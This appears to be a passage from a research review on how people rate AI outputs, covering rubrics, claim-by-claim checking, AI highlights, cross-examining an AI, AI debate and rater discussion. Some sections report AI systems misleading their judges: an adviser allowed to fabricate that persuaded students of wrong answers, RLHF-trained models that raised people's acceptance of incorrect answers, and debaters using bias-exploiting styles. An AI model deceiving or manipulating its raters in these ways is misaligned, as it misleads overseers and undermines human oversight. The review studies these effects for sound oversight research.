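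The wording of the criteria also affects how often AI judges agree with human ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested two changes to criteria written by experts. Adding a few brief examples to each criterion increased agreement, while having an AI model expand or rephrase the criteria reduced it by 15–20%. This fits the finding that plain-language instructions help jurors, but it doesn't show that clearer criteria made the human judges more accurate.

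Experiments therefore give some support to instructing people before the task. The jury experiments support early explanations and plain wording, and the rater experiments support practice with feedback, which jurors never get.

### Rubrics

The most direct test of rubrics with human raters is very small. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers for which earlier raters had said which answer was better. It favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each pair, experts who saw the user's request but not the answers wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six. For example, if somebody asks for a walking tour for elderly people, the rubric should ask about rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither.

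Two experienced annotators judged 100 of the pairs using the experts' rubrics and rubrics written by Gemini, Google's AI model. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. When Gemini was the judge, it chose the better answer 83% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 54% with its own. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the margin of error on 100 pairs is about 10 points, so the annotators did little better than chance with Gemini's rubrics.

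One request was for a detailed, fetishistic description of a celebrity's headless body. The experts' rubric required the answer to refuse, while the AI-written one rewarded answers that included the details the user wanted. A rater who carefully followed the AI-written rubric would have picked the wrong answer. Question trails could mislead jurors in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a rubric is better than none, because the annotators never judged the pairs without one. The good rubrics may have helped, the bad ones may have hurt, or both. No controlled test seems to have compared human experts who had a rubric with similar experts who didn't.

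Experiments with AI judges have made this comparison. In *RubricRAG* (2026), AI judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones with rubrics that people had written for each question than with broader rubrics or no rubric. A survey of research on rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites an experiment in which crude AI-written rubrics cut one model's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%. In the 100 pairs, switching to the AI-written rubrics lowered the humans' scores by 31 points and Gemini's by 29, so the humans don't seem to have ignored many foolish criteria that an AI judge would apply.

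Research on jurors and raters gives checklists some indirect support. The evidence from jurors is that question trails seem to help them apply the law, while the research on human raters only compares good rubrics with bad ones.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Most studies of rubrics instead measure agreement, or how often raters give the same answer. Raters with a shared rubric may agree more without being right more often. In the 100 pairs, two people who followed the AI-written rubrics in the same way could have agreed on every pair and been wrong on the same 39.

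Low agreement between raters is more informative about their accuracy than high agreement. When two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 40% of such questions, their error rates must add up to at least 40%, so they can't both be more than 80% accurate. High agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because both can give the same wrong answer.

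HealthBench (2025) tests AI systems' medical answers using 5,000 health conversations and rubrics that physicians wrote. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Their involvement is good evidence that the scores reflect what doctors think matters in an answer, but not that doctors apply the rubrics accurately, because the only check on one doctor's judgment is another doctor's.

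Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In each case, two or more physicians decided whether an AI's response met a single criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They marked the criterion as met about 77% of the time. Two people who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not hugely. If every case had a correct answer, at least 11% of all the judgments must have been wrong, since each split case contains at least one mistake. The true share could be much higher, because physicians who agreed may have made the same mistake.

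Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so training them to be equally strict would remove very little of the disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones.

Borderline answers were also hard to rate in *ClinConsensus* (2026). Two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and the other mostly senior, applied the same rubrics to AI answers about Chinese medical cases. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. The difficult answers often sounded plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency hospital care. A rubric can list this advice as a criterion without specifying how explicit it has to be.

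Scores can differ widely when raters don't share a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business school cases each wrote a rubric and used it to score AI answers. On one case, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Giving all three the same rubric would probably have narrowed the range, but it would not have shown which of them was right.

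Raters can also agree with each other and still misread a rubric. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people without specialist knowledge applied an expert's rubrics to AI-generated images. Their agreement was 0.64 for guide canes and 0.88 for Braille notetakers (portable devices for reading and writing Braille). But they lacked some background knowledge that the designer had assumed, and they occasionally interpreted the criteria differently than the designer intended. Plain wording alone might not have prevented this.

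### Seven items at 90%

Splitting a judgment into items also gives the rater more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a rubric has seven yes-or-no items and a rater judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If a mistake on one item doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, the chance of getting all seven right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

The rater makes at least one mistake on more than half of the outputs. To get all seven items right on 90% of outputs, the rater would need to be right on each item about 98.5% of the time.

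Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the answers. The developer could, for example, pass an output only if the rater marks all seven items as met. The table compares this rule with a single overall judgment that is right 80% of the time.

| True quality of the output | Passes the seven-item checklist | Passes the overall judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets all seven requirements | 48% | 80% |
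| Fails one of them | 5% | 20% |

The checklist rejects about half of the good outputs but lets through only a quarter as many flawed ones. It is the better choice if a missed flaw could do serious harm, as in medical advice, and the worse one if the developer mainly wants to keep good outputs.

A developer could instead count the items that each output meets and prefer the output with the higher count. Suppose one output truly meets all seven requirements and another meets only four. The rater will give the better output the higher count about 95% of the time, tie the two about 4% of the time, and reverse them only 1% of the time. Some mistakes cancel out, and the rest rarely close a gap of three items. If the outputs differ on only one item, the rater ranks them correctly just 63% of the time and ties them 26% of the time. Settling the ties by coin toss would raise the accuracy to about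 76%, which is still below the 80% accuracy of the single judgment.

A checklist can also work better than an overall judgment when a quick impression is likely to mislead. A rater who compares two answers as a whole may prefer the longer or more confident one, whereas having to answer whether the tour includes rest breaks makes the rater look for them.

All of this assumes that the rubric covers what matters and that the rater's mistakes on different items are independent. If all seven items depend on chemistry that the rater doesn't understand, the mistakes will cluster. The rater will then get all seven right more than 48% of the time, but will also get many wrong at once more often, and adding up the item scores will not cancel the errors. As with jurors who have deliberated together, seven related answers contain less information than seven independent ones.

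### Checking an answer one claim at a time

A rater can split an answer into separate claims or steps and check each one, instead of applying general criteria. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 125 American undergraduates in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each student judged ten AI-written solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error, and tried to identify the wrong step. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four formats.

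| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time, with colours and a summary | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is a poor measure of skill because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Finding the wrong step is a much better test, and students with the three new formats did better on it too. The differences in speed could easily be due to chance.

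The article reports the same statistical result for its overall comparisons of accuracy, error location and speed, which must be a copying mistake. In its separate comparisons between pairs of formats, the results for the step-by-step format only just reach statistical significance. That format also added colours and a summary of the problem, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from seeing one step at a time. The problems were easy enough for the students to solve themselves, which lay raters can't do with medical questions. The evidence for splitting answers therefore comes from raters, but it is indirect.

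People also disagree about individual claims. In *VeriTrail* (2025), five freelancers judged claims taken from AI answers. Their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody expressed uncertainty. Asking raters to flag their uncertainty may therefore be an easy way to find the claims that need a specialist.

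*VERISCORE* (2024) gives four reasons why annotators disagreed on nine claims:

- Someone misread a detail, such as a name.
- They interpreted the words differently, for example "can" in the claim and "could" in the evidence.
- The claim was long and complicated.
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and someone missed the connection.

Splitting answers into smaller pieces would help with long claims, but might make indirect connections between claims harder to see. It also can't catch an answer that gives a false impression even though each statement in it is true.

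### Source documents and glossaries

Raters need something to check claims against, so a counterpart to the juror notebook would be useful. But nobody seems to have measured whether a glossary makes raters more accurate, and there is little evidence about source documents either.

The HealthBench analysis suggests that physicians disagree partly because information is missing. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high in conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording as in conversations with no uncertainty. Disagreement was no more common than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in missing information could reduce disagreement, though they estimate that such gaps explain only about 3% of the variation. Nobody randomly assigned physicians to receive the missing information, and the analysis again measured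 agreement.

Supplying documents also creates work, because a rater may have to read several articles to check one sentence. The *VeriTrail* team gave annotators a smaller selection of articles and found that only 13% of claims required the full set. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) tested a display that ranks the evidence and lets people stop when they think they have seen enough. The test had only five participants, all with a computer science background, so it is weak evidence about raters in general. If an AI system selects the passages, it may also leave out the one that contradicts its answer.

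### Written reasons and marked passages

Taking notes helps jurors mainly by improving recall, which matters much less to a rater who can reread the output at any time. Writing might still make a rater think harder, as it seems to do for jurors. In an older study, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to give a reason for each rating of how relevant a web page was to a search. The ratings became more reliable, and once workers had some experience, giving reasons took almost no extra time. But judging whether a page fits a search is much easier than judging whether an AI's answer is true. There seems to be no comparable test with AI outputs, and research on juries doesn't support written reasons for this kind of rating either.

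Raters can also mark the words they think are wrong. Three people did this for AI-written text in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026). Their agreement about individual words was only 0.37 on the same scale, and they hardly agreed about which passages were misleading. They agreed much better on how many incorrect facts each system produced, so such marks may be good enough for comparing systems but less suitable for training a system on exactly which words were wrong.

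Highlights added by an AI can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to maths and reading questions, with two minutes for each answer and a pool in which half the answers were wrong. Some students saw answers in which the AI had highlighted the key facts, and others saw the same answers without highlights. Students with highlights took an average of 47 seconds per answer instead of 62, and accepted 84.5% of the correct answers instead of 78.8%. However, they caught only 54.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.2% for students without highlights. With about 30 students in each group, the margin of error on both comparisons is 12 or 13 points, so the drop in wrong answers caught is probably real, but the rise in correct answers accepted may be due to chance.

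The researchers estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy when more than about 75% of an AI's answers are correct, and they point out that real AI answers are usually right. But if 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, students with highlights would accept about 45 of the wrong ones, and students without them about 28. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses the term overreliance for accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect. For a developer who hires raters to find errors, a small gain on the correct answers doesn't make up for missing more of the wrong ones.

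The system that produced the answer also chose which facts to highlight for the students, whereas jurors write their own notes. Raters who had to find and mark the supporting facts themselves would be slower but might catch more errors.

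## Could questioning, opposing argument or discussion help people who rate AI outputs?

A rater who has clear guidelines and a good rubric may still be unable to tell whether an answer is true. The more active jury reforms suggest other kinds of help. Raters could ask the AI follow-up questions, as jurors question witnesses. They could read a critique of the answer or an opposing AI's argument, as jurors hear an opposing expert. They could also discuss the answer with other raters. Researchers have tested all of these on questions with known answers, usually by asking people for an answer and their confidence in it before and after the help.

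### Asking the AI questions

The judge and opposing lawyers review a juror's question before the witness hears it, whereas a rater directly questions the system that wrote the answer. In experiments, talking to an AI has tended to make people much more confident but not much better at spotting its mistakes.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for a little over a minute on average, and could change their answers. The researchers had assigned the AI an answer to argue for, and on the fifth question it always disagreed with the student. On that question, the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their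 accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Some of the rise in confidence comes from the design, because the fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about. Since the AI was right about half of the time, accuracy could improve only if the students could tell good arguments from bad ones, and they couldn't. The AI persuaded 82% of them when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

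The students in this experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and this helped them. An AI that had been right on the first four questions persuaded 95% of students on the fifth, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong on all four. In a second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Most raters are like the second group, because nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer they approved was true.

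In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of the students to give up the right answer. Among other students, who saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer without reasons, 17% did so. A rater who asks an AI to explain a wrong answer may therefore be more likely to accept it than a rater who never asks.

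People who know something about a subject are harder to mislead. On the first question students discussed, which they had usually felt sure about, the AI persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had also told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary AI system has no such instructions and is right more than half the time.

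Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They also received tips on how to cross-examine it. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI's direct answers.

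Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, the participant had got the AI to contradict itself or had worked out the answer by approaching the question in several ways. Skilful questioning therefore caught about a fifth of the AI's errors. It would probably catch fewer if the AI defended its wrong answers consistently.

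People can also feel that they understand a system better than they do. In the experiments in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants could explore an AI system's explanations through a dashboard or a chat. They reported relatively high understanding and trust but relied on the system too much, and improving the conversation did not fix this. The jurors who could question the DNA experts also felt they understood more than they did.

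Training can make this problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training models on human preferences. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, the model was no better at reading questions or programming tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its incorrect answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. A rater who questions a model like this is relying on answers from a system that was rewarded in training for sounding right.

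### Hearing the other side

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a setup in which the person can question a single AI adviser, which researchers randomly assign to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

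Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. They judged claims in 448 sessions with a debate, in which they could question both sides, and 448 with a single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had each person judge only one claim. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules. The table compares the results of both studies with those for conversations with an AI.

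| Experiment | Help | How often the AI was right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Conversation with one AI | About 50% | 51% | 47% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with one AI | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Arguments for both answers, then a conversation | 75% | 55% | 73% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 50% | 61% | 60% |
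| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | One of the two always was | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | One of the two always was | 41% | 58% |

(The 55% is the average for all of Recchia and colleagues' participants.)

The COVID-19 result is the more convincing of the two debate results. The judges started at about the same level in both kinds of session and ended ten points apart, although the 448 sessions in each group came from only 68 people and so weren't independent. The single adviser did most harm when it argued against a judge who was already right. In 140 such sessions, judges kept the correct answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of the sessions with one adviser and 9% of the debates. Debate therefore did better than the opposing expert in Levett and Kovera's mock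 jury experiment, who made jurors more sceptical of good and bad research alike.

The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after talking to one adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident a person was and whether the person was right. Someone who is always certain and correct scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. If their confidence ratings can be read as probabilities, the judges with one adviser would have scored better by always saying 50%. Judges were overconfident in both cases, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

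The gain in the 2026 experiment, from 41% to 58%, is harder to interpret because the judges in the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. If a debate only made them doubt their mistaken beliefs and guess instead, their accuracy would still rise to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of about 90 judges, which would give the final 58% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. With a single adviser, the judges became more confident but no more accurate.

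Both comparisons may overstate how well debate would work in practice, because their single adviser was right only half of the time. Developers usually want people to rate systems that are right much more often. If a system is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will be 90% accurate, which is better than a rater who reaches 70% after hearing a debate. But accepting every answer catches no errors, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that hearing both sides helps people catch them. Participants who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the AI had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

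In an experiment reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing a single human adviser. With AI debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate made no clear difference. For arguments of the same length, the AI systems supplied less than half as many quotations from the story as the people did, and they often repeated them.

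Akbir Khan and colleagues then repeated the hidden-text design with stronger AI systems in 2024. Carro and colleagues report that these debates helped human judges substantially, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues add that a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often. In a debate, both sides have the greater skill. These experiments resemble a trial, where the experts have seen data that the jurors haven't. Earlier studies found much less benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

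Having an opponent argue back doesn't remove the effect of a persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a style designed to exploit a common weakness in human judgment. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average debate might show a smaller effect. They also told the AI to use these styles, so the experiment didn't test whether a debater would learn them in training.

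Speaking order may have mattered even more, but the difference could also be due to how hard the stories were. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Because the order was the same in every version of a given story, these figures compare two stories with two others. Developers can easily deal with this problem by showing half of the raters the arguments in the opposite order.

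The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used the persuasive style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This might mean that learning to recognize such styles protects people, or that careful readers both notice them and judge better.

A critique gives the rater less to read than a debate, because it is a single commentary on the answer. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested a related kind of help with 106 freelancers. For each of 48 questions, the freelancers saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received the AI's own list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without research. For each wrong answer, experts had judged that at least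 one point on the list would probably lead a reader towards the truth. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

The kind of help raters get may matter more than the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with an AI's assistance. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but fuller assistance led them to rely too much on the AI. Similarly, in the experiment with highlighted answers, students who saw the AI's highlights missed more of its errors. If a critique gives a verdict without pointing to a source, raters have nothing to check and may simply copy the verdict.

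### Discussing a rating with other raters

Less research has looked at discussion between raters, and its results are less encouraging than the recordings of jurors correcting each other's facts. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people in small groups read an AI debate separately, answered, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in an online chat. The debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, and after the discussion it was 62%.

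Juries may differ because jurors can pool what each has remembered or noted from days of testimony, while people who have all just read the same short debate have few facts to give one another. Raters judging a long answer against several source documents would be more like jurors, especially if each had read a different document, but this seems to be untested.

Discussion might instead teach raters to do the task better on their own. In *Cicero* (2018), online workers discussed how to label pieces of text and then answered new questions alone. On one task, workers who had discussed their answers got 73.9% right, compared with 66.7% for workers who had not. On another, the figures were 52.0% and 46.7%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and each worker answered only four questions on the first task and one on the second.

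In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A rater is therefore less likely to follow a mistaken colleague than a mistaken AI, though 65% is still high.

#### What a majority vote can and can't do

Developers often collect several ratings of the same output and take the majority, with no discussion. Suppose that three raters judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

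0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any single rater. Now suppose that an answer is misleading, so that each rater has only a 40% chance of judging it correctly:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

The majority is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. More raters would make the problem worse, because voting corrects mistakes that differ from rater to rater but reinforces a mistake that most raters share. With nine raters, the majority would be right 73% of the time on the ordinary answers and 27% on the misleading ones.

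Carro and colleagues' data show some of this pattern. They recalculated their results as if small groups of judges had voted. Before the debate, individual judges were right slightly less than half of the time and majorities 43% of the time. After it, individuals were right 61% of the time and majorities 62.5%. The researchers call voting the best of their group methods because its accuracy rose by nearly 20 points, but nearly all of that rise came from the debate and the low starting point.

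They also gave more weight to more confident judges, which raised the final figure to 65%. Confidence was a useful guide here, since judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time. It would be a poor guide after a conversation with a single persuasive AI, as in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, where students were 76% sure on average but 47% accurate.

#### Why raters should answer before they talk

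If raters talk before rating, they may all follow whoever speaks first or most confidently. Three ratings then contain no more information than one, and the majority's accuracy in the example falls from 64.8% back to 60%. Recording each rating before the discussion keeps those ratings independent, so a majority vote can still be more accurate than a single rater. It also lets the developer check whether discussion improves accuracy, by comparing ratings from before and after on questions with known answers.

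Recording the ratings before discussion also preserves disagreements. Three raters who are each right 60% of the time will split 72% of the time, and a developer can send those outputs to a specialist. Discussion would remove many of these splits, whether or not the raters settled on the right answer.

Discussion could still be useful as a second step, particularly for the misleading answers. When each of the three raters has a 40% chance of being right, at least one of them is right 78% of the time. In 43% of cases exactly one is right and is outvoted. Discussion can correct the result in those cases if the rater who noticed the flaw can explain it to the other two, but they might instead persuade that rater to agree with them.

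Carro and colleagues saw AI judges give way to a majority. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, and a judge in the majority 8% of the time. When the researchers required the panel to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. People may give way less readily than copies of one model do, but the experiment is a reason not to require raters to agree. Unlike most juries, raters don't have to reach a common verdict, so a developer can keep a well-argued minority rating alongside the others.
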